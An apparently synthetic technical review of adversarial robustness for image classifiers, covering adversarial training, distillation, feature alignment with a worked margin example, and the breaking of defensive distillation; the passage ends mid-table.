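# Knowledge distillation and feature alignment for adversarially robust neural networks

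## Adversarial training, distillation and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice, and an ordinary network has almost no resistance to it. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this problem, includes one undefended network for reference, which classifies 94.78% of clean test images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones.

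Adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, is the defence that has held up best. It still leaves many images vulnerable and lowers accuracy on clean ones. Knowledge distillation was developed separately, to train one network (the student) to copy the outputs of another, usually larger one (the teacher). Feature alignment trains the student to match a target set of internal activations. Researchers now add both to adversarial training, and the target may come from a robust teacher, a frozen pretrained model or the network's own response to the clean image.

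### Layers, features and logits

A network passes an image through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, combines them with learned weights and outputs new numbers, which are the features at that layer. The last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the layer just before it is the penultimate layer. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

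$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest logit. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the true class $y$. The loss is near zero when $p_y$ is near one, and it grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero.

### The attacker's budget

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define an adversarial example as $x' = x + \delta$, where $x$ is an image with true class $y$ and the largest logit for $x'$ belongs to another class. Without a limit on $\delta$, the attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class. Every test therefore fixes a threat model, which consists of a norm that measures the size of $\delta$ and a budget $\varepsilon$, the maximum size allowed.

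The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Digital images store each pixel as red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, and most software divides these by 255 before passing them to the network, so budgets are usually written as fractions of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8, about 3% of the full range. This is the usual budget for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and much larger images, the usual budget is 4/255.

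The ℓ2 norm is the overall length of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The common CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and within this budget the attacker can change a single value by about 127 steps or every value by a little over 2 steps. An ℓ∞ attack that moves every value by 8 steps has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so the two budgets are far from equivalent, and robust accuracies measured under them are not comparable.

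### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the worst version of it that the budget permits. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, write the objective in its standard form, here with $\mathcal{L}$ for the cross-entropy loss and $\theta$ for the weights of the network $f$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i\big)$$

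The inner maximisation holds the weights fixed and searches for the altered image with the highest loss. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. As the weights change, old adversarial examples stop working, so the search must be repeated for every batch of images.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a real network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats this step under the ℓ∞ norm:

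$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each value moves by exactly $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that has left the budget or the valid pixel range. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues use ten steps with $\alpha = 2/255$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$. A value that starts at 100 and keeps moving upwards reaches 108 after four steps, and the projection keeps it there.

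Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, on top of the pass that updates the weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite an estimate that a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long to train as an ordinary one. Robust networks also tend to be less accurate on clean images. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) compares the models on RobustBench with ordinary networks. In comparisons between identical architectures, the robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images (at the 8/255 budget) and 8.5 points less accurate on clean ImageNet images.

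TRADES, a 2019 variant that many later methods build on, makes this trade-off adjustable. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, set its loss beside the standard one:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(y, f_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

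CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_c p_c \log(p_c/q_c)$, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Standard adversarial training trains the network to classify the attacked image correctly and leaves the clean image out of the loss. TRADES instead trains it to classify the clean image correctly and penalises disagreement between the clean and attacked predictions. The KL term does not use the label, so a misclassified clean image adds nothing to it if the attack leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

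Robustness does not always rise with $\lambda$, although a larger $\lambda$ should trade clean accuracy for robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 2 to 6 for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, but robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with $\lambda = 3$ and then slipped to 70.69%.

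Adversarial training also has its own form of overfitting, called robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising (Lee and Chung, 2026, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*). It is usually measured as the best robust test accuracy of the run minus the last. Robust overfitting complicates comparisons, because a new method may only be preventing a decline that early stopping alone would have prevented. RobustBench lists the original PGD training of 2018 at 44.04% robust accuracy and TRADES, on the same architecture, at 53.08%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping, from the 2020 paper that drew attention to robust overfitting, is listed at 53.42%, though on a network twice as wide.

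### Distillation and temperature

A label in a dataset contains only the name of the right class. A trained teacher outputs a probability for every class, and these soft labels also encode which wrong answers are nearly right. The difficulty is that a confident teacher's probabilities are almost as bare as the label. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean dealt with this in 2015 by dividing the logits by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax:

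$$p_c(\tau) = \frac{e^{z_c/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose a teacher looks at a photograph of a cat and outputs logits of 10 for cat, 5 for dog and 0 for truck.

| Class | Logit | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10 | 99.33% | 50.65% |
| Dog | 5 | 0.67% | 30.72% |
| Truck | 0 | 0.005% | 18.63% |

At temperature 1 the dog and truck entries are so small that they hardly affect the loss. At temperature 10 the order is the same, but the student now gets a usable signal that the picture resembles a dog more than a truck. The full distillation loss mixes this with the ordinary label:

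$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} = (1-w)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, p^{\text{student}}(1)\big) + w\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\text{teacher}}(\tau)\,\|\,p^{\text{student}}(\tau)\big)$$

The weight $w$ controls how much the student learns from the teacher rather than the label. Dividing the logits by $\tau$ shrinks the KL term's gradients by a factor of roughly $\tau^2$. Multiplying the term by $\tau^2$ offsets this, so changing the temperature does not also change the balance between the two terms.

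Both terms use only clean images, and neither requires the student to give the same answer under attack. Lee and Chung distinguish this approach from adversarial distillation, which uses adversarial examples in the student's part of the loss, within the same min-max scheme as adversarial training.

### Why a weak attack flatters a defence

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can check every change, so testers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. Because an attack can miss changes that would cause errors, the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a weaker attack gives a higher number.

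AutoAttack, the common test since 2020, reduces this problem by running four attacks in sequence. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one maximising the cross-entropy and the other a loss computed from differences between logits. The third searches for the smallest change that moves the image into another class. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random square patches of colour and keeps those that bring the image closer to being misclassified.

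*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for four robust ImageNet classifiers under both plain PGD and AutoAttack. A ResNet-101 scores 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack, while Swin-L, a large transformer, scores 63.9% and 62.3%. A paper that reports only PGD can therefore show an advantage of two or four points that a better attack would remove.

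Much larger errors come from gradient masking, where a model appears robust only because the attack cannot find useful gradients. A network that rounds its inputs has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow, even though adversarial examples still exist. Defensive distillation, an early defence that relied on a high temperature, failed in this way. RobustBench has three conditions meant to exclude such cases: a model must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, produce its output without randomness, and classify without running an optimisation loop.

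AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of some defences, and RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has obtained. One 2020 defence replaced the network's usual activation function with one that keeps only the largest values in each layer. Its robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under Square Attack with thirty restarts. A 2021 entry attached an extra block to an existing robust network and scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of nearly five points over the original network's 66.56%. Testers then crafted attacks on the original network and applied them to the modified one, whose robust accuracy dropped to 64.20%, lower than the original's. Attacks fitted to a particular defence in this way are called adaptive. The risk of overestimating robustness is especially relevant to work on features, because a 2019 method that reshaped a network's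 hidden features to keep the classes apart is at the bottom of the RobustBench table, with a robust accuracy of 0.28%.

Even AutoAttack underestimates the worst case. Scionis and colleagues built other combinations of attacks that matched or beat it on 10 of 13 defences under the ℓ∞ norm. They also object to testing at a single perturbation budget, because a model that is more robust than another at a small $\varepsilon$ can be less robust at a larger $\varepsilon$. When they varied the budget on ImageNet, all ten models they ranked moved by at least two places.

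### Robust accuracy in 2026

As of April 2026, the RobustBench leader on CIFAR-10 is a WideResNet-94-16, a very large convolutional network trained partly on 300 million synthetic images from a diffusion model. Its robust accuracy is 73.71%. MeanSparse, a filter that flattens small variations in the features of an already trained network, has a higher AutoAttack score of 75.28%, so Bunzel names it the most robust model. However, an adaptive attack lowers MeanSparse's robust accuracy to 73.10%, so it ranks second.

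The leaderboard is also out of date. Its newest entries are from 2024, and it omits at least two stronger results. Wu and colleagues trained a large vision transformer for 10,000 passes over the data and reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10. The improvement on ImageNet is much larger. Wang and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on more than a billion web images and raised the best result from 59.6% to 71.0%.

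| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, leaderboard first | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2, unlisted | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, leaderboard first | 75.22% | 42.66% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ViT-L/2, unlisted | 82.45% | 44.07% | Wu and colleagues |
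| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse, highest listed | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14, unlisted | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |

The listed ImageNet figure is probably too high. It is an AutoAttack score for MeanSparse, and adaptive attacks have lowered the score of each MeanSparse entry near the top of the CIFAR tables by two to three points. A similar drop would bring the ImageNet figure down to the 59.6% that Swin-L scores without the MeanSparse filter.

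The methods in the following sections typically gain one or two points, which is small against this background but not negligible. Wu and colleagues gained 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 by training the same network three times as long, and 0.9 by using a larger one. Chance also affects the scores. At a robust accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 1.5 points with 1,000 test images and about 0.5 with CIFAR-10's full 10,000. The same Swin-L model scores 62.3% on the 1,000 images in Reznik and colleagues' comparison and 59.6% on RobustBench's 5,000.

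Distillation studies also tend to use much smaller students than these record-holders, commonly ResNet-18. The best RobustBench entry for ResNet-18 without extra or synthetic data has a robust accuracy of 52.48%, and a close variant trained with 100 million synthetic images reaches 58.50%. For a student of that size, 54% would therefore be a real advance without extra data but a poor result with synthetic data.

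## What it means to align a network's internal features

Feature alignment adds one term to the training loss. The term measures how far the network's features are from a target, and training reduces it alongside the classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} + \lambda \, d\big(P(h(x')),\, t\big)$$

Here $h(x')$ is the student's feature vector or map at a chosen layer, and $t$ is the target. The projection $P$ maps the student's features to the target's shape, and $d$ is a distance. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is usually the adversarial training loss or TRADES. The coefficient $\lambda$ weights the alignment term and is separate from the $\lambda$ in TRADES. For instance, Huang and colleagues add 1.2 times a cosine loss to TRADES and take the target from a frozen diffusion model.

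The projection and the target are used only during training. The finished classifier has the same layers and runs at the same speed as one trained without alignment.

### Hints and attention maps

Feature alignment comes from model compression, where the aim is a small network that is nearly as accurate as a large one. In *FitNets*, Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014) wanted students that were thinner but deeper than their teacher, and ordinary training often failed on such networks. They therefore used the output of a middle layer of the teacher, which they called a hint, as the target for a middle layer of the student. A small convolutional layer, the regressor, converted the student's narrower features to the teacher's shape, and the loss was half the squared Euclidean distance between the converted features and the hint.

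FitNets differs from the template in using the hint loss in a separate training stage rather than as an added term. This stage trains only the lower part of the student, and a later stage trains the whole network on labels and soft labels. The choice of target mattered a good deal. When Romero and colleagues trained the middle layer to predict class labels instead of the teacher's features, their 19-layer student failed to learn. With label targets at every layer, the student did learn, but it reached only 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.61% with hints.

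That 91.61% was also higher than the teacher's 90.18%, although the student had 2.5 million parameters and the teacher had 9 million. The student's greater depth explains part of this, since the teacher had only five layers. A cleaner comparison comes from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, on which Romero and colleagues trained one small network in three ways. Its error was 1.9% with labels alone, 0.65% with soft labels and 0.51% with both soft labels and hints, so most of the improvement came from soft labels.

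Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, kept the alignment term in the loss alongside the labels. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of channels, each of which is a grid of activations. They squared the activations and summed them over the channels, which leaves a single map of where in the image the network responds strongly. (This "attention" is unrelated to the attention layers of a transformer.) Each map is then written out as a vector and scaled to length one. With $u_j$ for the student's scaled map at layer $j$ and $v_j$ for the teacher's, the added term is

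$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j \| u_j - v_j \|_2$$

where $j$ runs over the chosen layers and $\beta$ sets the weight. For a 16-layer student on CIFAR-10 and a teacher twice as wide, attention transfer cut the error from 8.77% to 7.93%. Copying the full activations only got it to 8.51%. The attention maps won in all four of the teacher–student pairs that Zagoruyko and Komodakis tried, although a map contains no information about which channels were active. Soft labels alone did better still on this pair, at 7.41%.

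In *A Comprehensive Overhaul of Feature Distillation*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2019) objected that such summaries discard useful information. They copied features from just before the ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative values with zero. The student must match the teacher's positive values, but when the target is negative, any student value below it adds nothing to the loss, because the ReLU will turn both into zero. Their ResNet-50 student had an ImageNet error of 21.65%, compared with 21.69% for its much larger ResNet-152 teacher. So the better methods on both sides of this disagreement copy only part of the teacher's features. These results are on clean images and do not show that a student inherits robustness.

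### Five choices

The first step in aligning features is to choose a layer. Romero and colleagues warned that a deeper target leaves the student less freedom, and chose a middle layer. Zagoruyko and Komodakis found that the choice hardly mattered. Aligning only one of their network's three stages gave errors between 7.96% and 8.11%, compared with 7.93% for aligning all three. Robustness is a reason to prefer the penultimate layer, because only a linear layer follows it, so the effect of a feature change on the predicted class is easy to calculate.

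The projection can be as simple as average pooling, which replaces each channel's grid with its mean. It can also be a linear layer or a small network, trained along with the student. Its size matters in practice. If the student's map is 10×10, the teacher's is 8×8 and both have 64 channels, a fully connected projection needs 26 million weights, ten times as many as the whole FitNets student, while a 3×3 convolution needs about 37,000. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a more elaborate version that hides random parts of the student's map and trains two convolutional layers to produce the teacher's features from the rest.

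A trained projection also lets the student's features differ from the teacher's, which seems to help. In the segmentation experiments of *A Simple and Generic Framework for Feature Distillation via Channel-wise Transformation* (2023), students that copied the teacher's features directly ended up closer to them in Euclidean distance, yet segmented images markedly worse than students with a learned transformation. A low alignment loss is therefore not evidence of a good student. The proposed explanation is that a small student cannot satisfy a strict copying loss and still learn its task.

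For the distance, the usual options are squared Euclidean distance, cosine and a contrastive loss. The cosine of two vectors depends only on the angle between them. As Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, note, a cosine loss is equivalent to squared Euclidean distance after scaling both vectors to length one:

$$\left\| \frac{a}{\|a\|} - \frac{b}{\|b\|} \right\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$$

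A contrastive loss also takes account of the targets of other images. With $z_i$ for the projected student features of image $i$, $s$ for cosine similarity and $\tau$ for a temperature, a common form is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(z_i,\,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s(z_i,\,t_k)/\tau}}$$

This is small only if the features are closer to their own target than to the targets of the other images in the batch.

The student can receive either clean or attacked images. With attacked images, the loss directly penalises the change that the attack causes in the student's features. Robust representation matching, a method that transfers a robust teacher's features, uses only clean images. This avoids the computation that PGD requires, but the student's robustness then depends on whether matching the teacher's features on clean images also makes it behave like the teacher on nearby images. If the student receives attacked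 images, the designer must also choose whether the attack maximises the classification loss, the feature distance or both.

The last choice is whose features to use as the target. Features from a robust teacher or a frozen pretrained model stay fixed throughout training. Using the student's own features on the clean image avoids the need for a second network, but this target changes with every update, which creates a problem discussed below.

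| Choice | Romero and colleagues | Zagoruyko and Komodakis | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Middle | End of each group of layers | Penultimate |
| Projection | Convolutional layer | Squares summed over channels | Three-layer network |
| Distance | Squared Euclidean | Euclidean, on maps of length one | Cosine |
| Student's image | Clean | Clean | Attacked |
| Target | Teacher's middle layer | Teacher's attention maps | Pooled features of a frozen diffusion model |

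### From a small feature gap to an unchanged class

The argument that alignment should help against attacks starts with how layers amplify small changes. If a layer never stretches the difference between two inputs by more than a factor $L_k$, then $L_k$ is a Lipschitz constant of that layer. The factors multiply, so a network $f$ with $K$ layers satisfies

$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| \le L_1 L_2 \cdots L_K \, \|\delta\|$$

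Christian Szegedy and colleagues made this argument in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that introduced adversarial examples in deep networks. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the largest singular value of a layer's weight matrix can serve as its $L_k$. For an eight-layer ImageNet network, they obtained values between 2.75 and 11, but the product of these values is about 790,000. A small bound would prove that the network is not vulnerable, but one this large leaves the question open.

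Alignment trains the network to keep the feature gap $\|h(x') - h(x)\|$ small, rather than limiting the factor of each lower layer. Only the layers above the aligned features can then amplify the remaining gap. In the eight-layer network, the three layers after the last convolution have bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4, so a gap of 1 at the last convolution can move the logits by at most 50, and a gap of 1 at the penultimate layer by at most 4. *Using Feature Alignment Can Improve Clean Average Precision and Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Huang and Pan, 2020) applies the same reasoning to a middle layer of an object detector.

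At the penultimate layer the argument gives an exact condition. The logit of class $c$ is $w_c \cdot h + b_c$, where $w_c$ is a vector of weights and $b_c$ a constant. The margin of the true class $y$ over a rival $j$ is the difference between their logits:

$$m_j = (w_y - w_j)\cdot h(x) + b_y - b_j$$

If the attack changes the features by $\Delta = h(x') - h(x)$, the constants cancel and the margin changes by $(w_y - w_j)\cdot\Delta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is never larger in size than $\|w_y - w_j\|\,\|\Delta\|$. The class therefore cannot change as long as

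$$\|\Delta\| < \frac{m_j}{\|w_y - w_j\|} \quad \text{for every rival class } j$$

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) uses the same inequality to certify networks. It replaces the measured gap $\|\Delta\|$ with an upper bound, $L_{\text{sub}}\|\delta\|$, where $L_{\text{sub}}$ is a Lipschitz constant for all the layers below the last. Unlike a measured gap, this bound covers every attack of a given ℓ2 size.

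### A worked example

Suppose a network has two features and one rival class. A clean image has features $h(x) = (3, 4)$, so its margin over the rival class, $1.2h_1 + 1.6h_2 - 7$, is 3. The weight difference $(1.2, 1.6)$ has length 2, so the predicted class cannot change if the feature gap is below $3/2 = 1.5$.

| Features of the attacked image | Euclidean gap | Cosine with (3, 4) | Margin | Class |
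|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 1.41 | 0.96 | 2.6 | Holds |
| (2.1, 2.8) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | Tie |
| (6.2, 1.6) | 4 | 0.78 | 3 | Holds |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 4 | 1 | −5 | Flips |

The features (4, 3) are within the limit, so the predicted class does not change. At (2.1, 2.8), the gap is exactly 1.5 and the margin is zero, so any looser limit would allow the class to change.

In the two rows with a gap of 4, the features have moved the same distance in different directions. At (6.2, 1.6) they have moved at right angles to the weight difference, so the margin is unchanged. At (0.6, 0.8) they have moved directly against it, and the class flips. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and Euclidean distance does not distinguish a harmless change from one that flips the class. *Function-Consistent Feature Distillation* (2023) makes the same criticism of Euclidean losses in ordinary distillation,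 and adds a loss for how the later layers respond to the features.

Cosine loss does worse here. The attacked features (0.6, 0.8) are a shorter vector in the same direction as the clean ones, so the cosine loss is zero even though the prediction is wrong. The harmless features (6.2, 1.6) have the highest cosine loss in the table. The failure at (0.6, 0.8) depends on the constant −7. Without it, shrinking the features would shrink the margin in proportion without changing its sign, so cosine alignment is safer for a classifier whose last layer has no constants.

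An adversarial training loss would still penalize the error. With two classes, the cross-entropy is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$ for a margin $m$, which is 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 5.01 at −5. This is one reason methods with a cosine loss also apply a label loss to attacked images.

### Where the argument is weak

The condition requires a small gap for every change within the budget, but training only makes the gap small for the attacked versions of training images that PGD found. More attack steps help, as does an attack that maximises the feature distance itself, but neither covers the whole budget. A certificate would, but the radius it guarantees can be very conservative. On an ordinary small network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated a guaranteed radius roughly 80 times smaller than the smallest successful attack they could find. The looseness of the multiplied bounds accounted for a factor of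 about 40 of this. For transformers the product is not finite, because standard self-attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). In practice, the Lipschitz argument motivates alignment but doesn't guarantee robustness, so the evidence has to come from strong attacks.

Euclidean distance captures differences in feature magnitude, which cosine similarity ignores, but it also depends on the overall scale of the features. Dividing all the features by 10 and multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 leaves every logit unchanged, for clean and attacked images alike, but makes the feature gap 10 times smaller and its square 100 times smaller. If the target is the network's own clean response, training can lower the loss in this way without making any image more robust. A fixed teacher prevents this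 because its features set the scale. Studies that report a smaller feature gap as evidence of robustness should divide the gap by the margin measured in feature space, which removes the effect of scale.

The projection is another weakness, since the last layer uses $h$ but the loss constrains only $P(h)$. Suppose $P$ in the worked example were $0.8h_1 - 0.6h_2$. Both (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) would project to zero, so the alignment would be perfect even though the class flips. Average pooling similarly discards position. A 2×2 map with an 8 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere has a mean of 2, and so does a map with the 8 in the bottom right. This is harmless for many image classifiers, because they pool their features before the last layer. Detectors and segmentation networks depend on position, so for them the loss misses changes that matter. Aligning whole maps avoids this problem. Attention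 maps also preserve position, but they cannot capture activity moving from one channel to another.

With a teacher's features as the target there is one more step. The condition concerns the gap between the student's own clean and attacked features, and the triangle inequality gives

$$\|h(x') - h(x)\| \le \|h(x') - t\| + \|h(x) - t\|$$

when no projection intervenes. Both the clean and the attacked features have to be near the target, so a loss on only one of them leaves half of the limit open.

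### Constant features and stop-gradient

If the target is the network's own response to the clean image, the network can trivially reach zero loss by outputting the same features for every image. No attack can then change the features, but the network can no longer distinguish a cat from a truck. Researchers call this collapse, and it is a known danger in self-supervised learning, which trains a network on unlabelled images by making two altered versions of one picture produce similar features.

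Chen and He trained a network called SimSiam on ImageNet without labels, then fitted a linear classifier to its frozen features. The classifier reached 67.7% accuracy. When they removed one operation, stop-gradient, the loss fell almost immediately to its minimum and the features became constant. Accuracy was then 0.1%, which is chance level with 1,000 classes.

Stop-gradient treats one side of the comparison as a constant when computing the update. Suppose a feature is 3 for the clean image and 1 for the attacked one. Minimizing the plain squared distance pushes both values towards 2. With stop-gradient on the clean side, the update is computed only to raise the attacked value towards 3. This is the sensible direction for robustness, since the clean response is usually the correct one. The clean value can still change, however, because the same weights produce both values.

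Stop-gradient does not prevent collapse by itself either. SimSiam has a small extra network, the predictor, on the side that receives the gradient. Without the predictor, accuracy was again 0.1% even with stop-gradient in place. Chen and He's loss compares the two versions in both directions, so without a predictor, stop-gradient halves the update but leaves its direction unchanged. According to *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022), small networks trained on large datasets are likely to collapse despite these precautions.

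In adversarial training, the label loss is the main protection against collapse. On ten equally common classes, a network with constant features has a cross-entropy of at least $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. But if a working network has a label loss of 1.5, a collapsed network can still have a lower total loss once the working network's alignment term $\lambda d$ exceeds 0.8. This limits how heavily self-alignment can be weighted, and the limit is lower in robust training than in ordinary training because the label loss stays higher.

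Partial collapse, where only some classes merge, is harder to notice. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, studied it by training image features and a vector for each class to match each other. Accuracy on the training set rose quickly, then fell as the class vectors slowly drew together. In their model, a minority of images that the network cannot fit to their class pull the vectors of different classes towards one another. A linear projection combined with stop-gradient kept the classes apart on MNIST, and fixed labels remove the problem. In adversarial training, the network cannot fit many images under attack, so the same pull may well exist, though Yao and colleagues did not test this. A fixed teacher rules out the trivial solution because constant features cannot match targets that differ from image to image.

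### Matching predictions, matching gradients and filtering features

Feature alignment is easy to confuse with three other techniques. One is prediction matching, which compares class probabilities instead of features. In Zou, Zhang and colleagues' *DARD* (2025), for example, the loss compares the student's prediction for the attacked image with the teacher's soft labels for the clean one. TRADES uses the student's own prediction for the clean image instead of the teacher's. In the worked example, a prediction loss would rightly penalise the move to (0.6, 0.8) but not the harmless move to (6.2, 1.6). However, prediction matching requires the teacher and student to have the same classes. A self-supervised model has no classes, so a student can copy only its features.

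Input-gradient matching compares how the student's and teacher's losses change when each pixel changes. Two networks can have identical features for an image and still respond very differently to a small alteration of it, just as two curves can cross at a point with different slopes. Zagoruyko and Komodakis tried this as well, adding the distance between the two networks' gradients to the training loss. For a small network on CIFAR-10, it reduced the clean error from 13.5% to 12.1%, while matching attention maps reduced it to 11.2%. Gradient matching also requires more computation, because differentiating through a gradient takes a second backward pass.

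Feature denoising adds a filter between the network's layers, such as MeanSparse, that removes small variations from the features and stays in place at test time. Such filters can also make gradients less useful to an attacker, an effect called gradient masking, and MeanSparse scored lower under adaptive attacks. Alignment adds nothing to the network at test time, so there is no extra component to attack or bypass, but gradient masking can still arise during training.

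## Distilling a robust teacher's predictions

Distillation first became a defence in a form that had no robust teacher. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed defensive distillation, in which the teacher is an ordinary network and the student has the same architecture. The aim was a smoother network rather than a smaller one. The procedure has four steps:

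1. Train the teacher on the labels at a high temperature $\tau$.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and store its soft labels.
3. Train the student on those soft labels, again at temperature $\tau$.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 when the student classifies new images.

Papernot and colleagues reported that defensive distillation cut the success rate of an attack that alters a small number of pixels from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It also shrank the gradients that the attack follows by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. They argued that this should happen because the derivative of each output probability with respect to each pixel contains a factor of $1/\tau$, so for fixed logits a higher temperature $\tau$ makes the network less sensitive to its input.

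But a student trained at temperature 100 learns to output logits about 100 times larger, which cancels the division. The fourth step then removes the division and leaves the large logits in place. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) measured this on MNIST. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at temperature 100.

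The cat photograph from the first section has logits of 10 for cat, 5 for dog and 0 for truck. To give the same probabilities at temperature 100, the network needs logits of 1000, 500 and 0. At temperature 1, these larger logits give dog a probability of about $10^{-217}$, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer rounds it to zero, and the gradient of the loss becomes zero too. The attack then has no gradient to follow, although the decision boundary between cat and dog may not have moved.

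The remedy is to divide the logits by 100 again before computing the gradient. This does not change which logit is largest, so any adversarial example found this way also fools the original network. With this and two other small changes, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images and altered 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% of images against an undistilled network, although they had tuned it for distilled ones.

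Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced attacks that work directly on the logits and succeeded on every tested image from MNIST and CIFAR-10 under each of three norms. Distillation raised the average length of a successful ℓ2 change from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST the length was unrelated to the temperature (a correlation of −0.05 for temperatures from 1 to 100). Adversarial examples made on an undefended network also fooled the distilled one if the first network misclassified them with high confidence, so an attacker doesn't need the distilled network's gradients.

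Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign attack, which takes a single large step. Carlini and Wagner found that dividing the logits did not make this attack succeed, and they could not explain why. The defence still fails, however, because their other attacks succeed against it.

### Copying a robust teacher on clean images

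The teacher in defensive distillation was not robust. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) tested whether an adversarially trained teacher would produce more robust students. They trained the students to match the teacher's soft labels on clean images only, with no loss term for the true labels. The main student was MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones that has 2.3 million parameters. They measured robustness with a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

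With an ordinary teacher, the students had a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The robust teachers gave very uneven results:

| Dataset | Teacher | Teacher robust | Student | Student clean | Student robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, adversarial training | 44.46% | ResNet-18 | 76.13% | 40.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, adversarial training | 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 76.86% | 38.21% |
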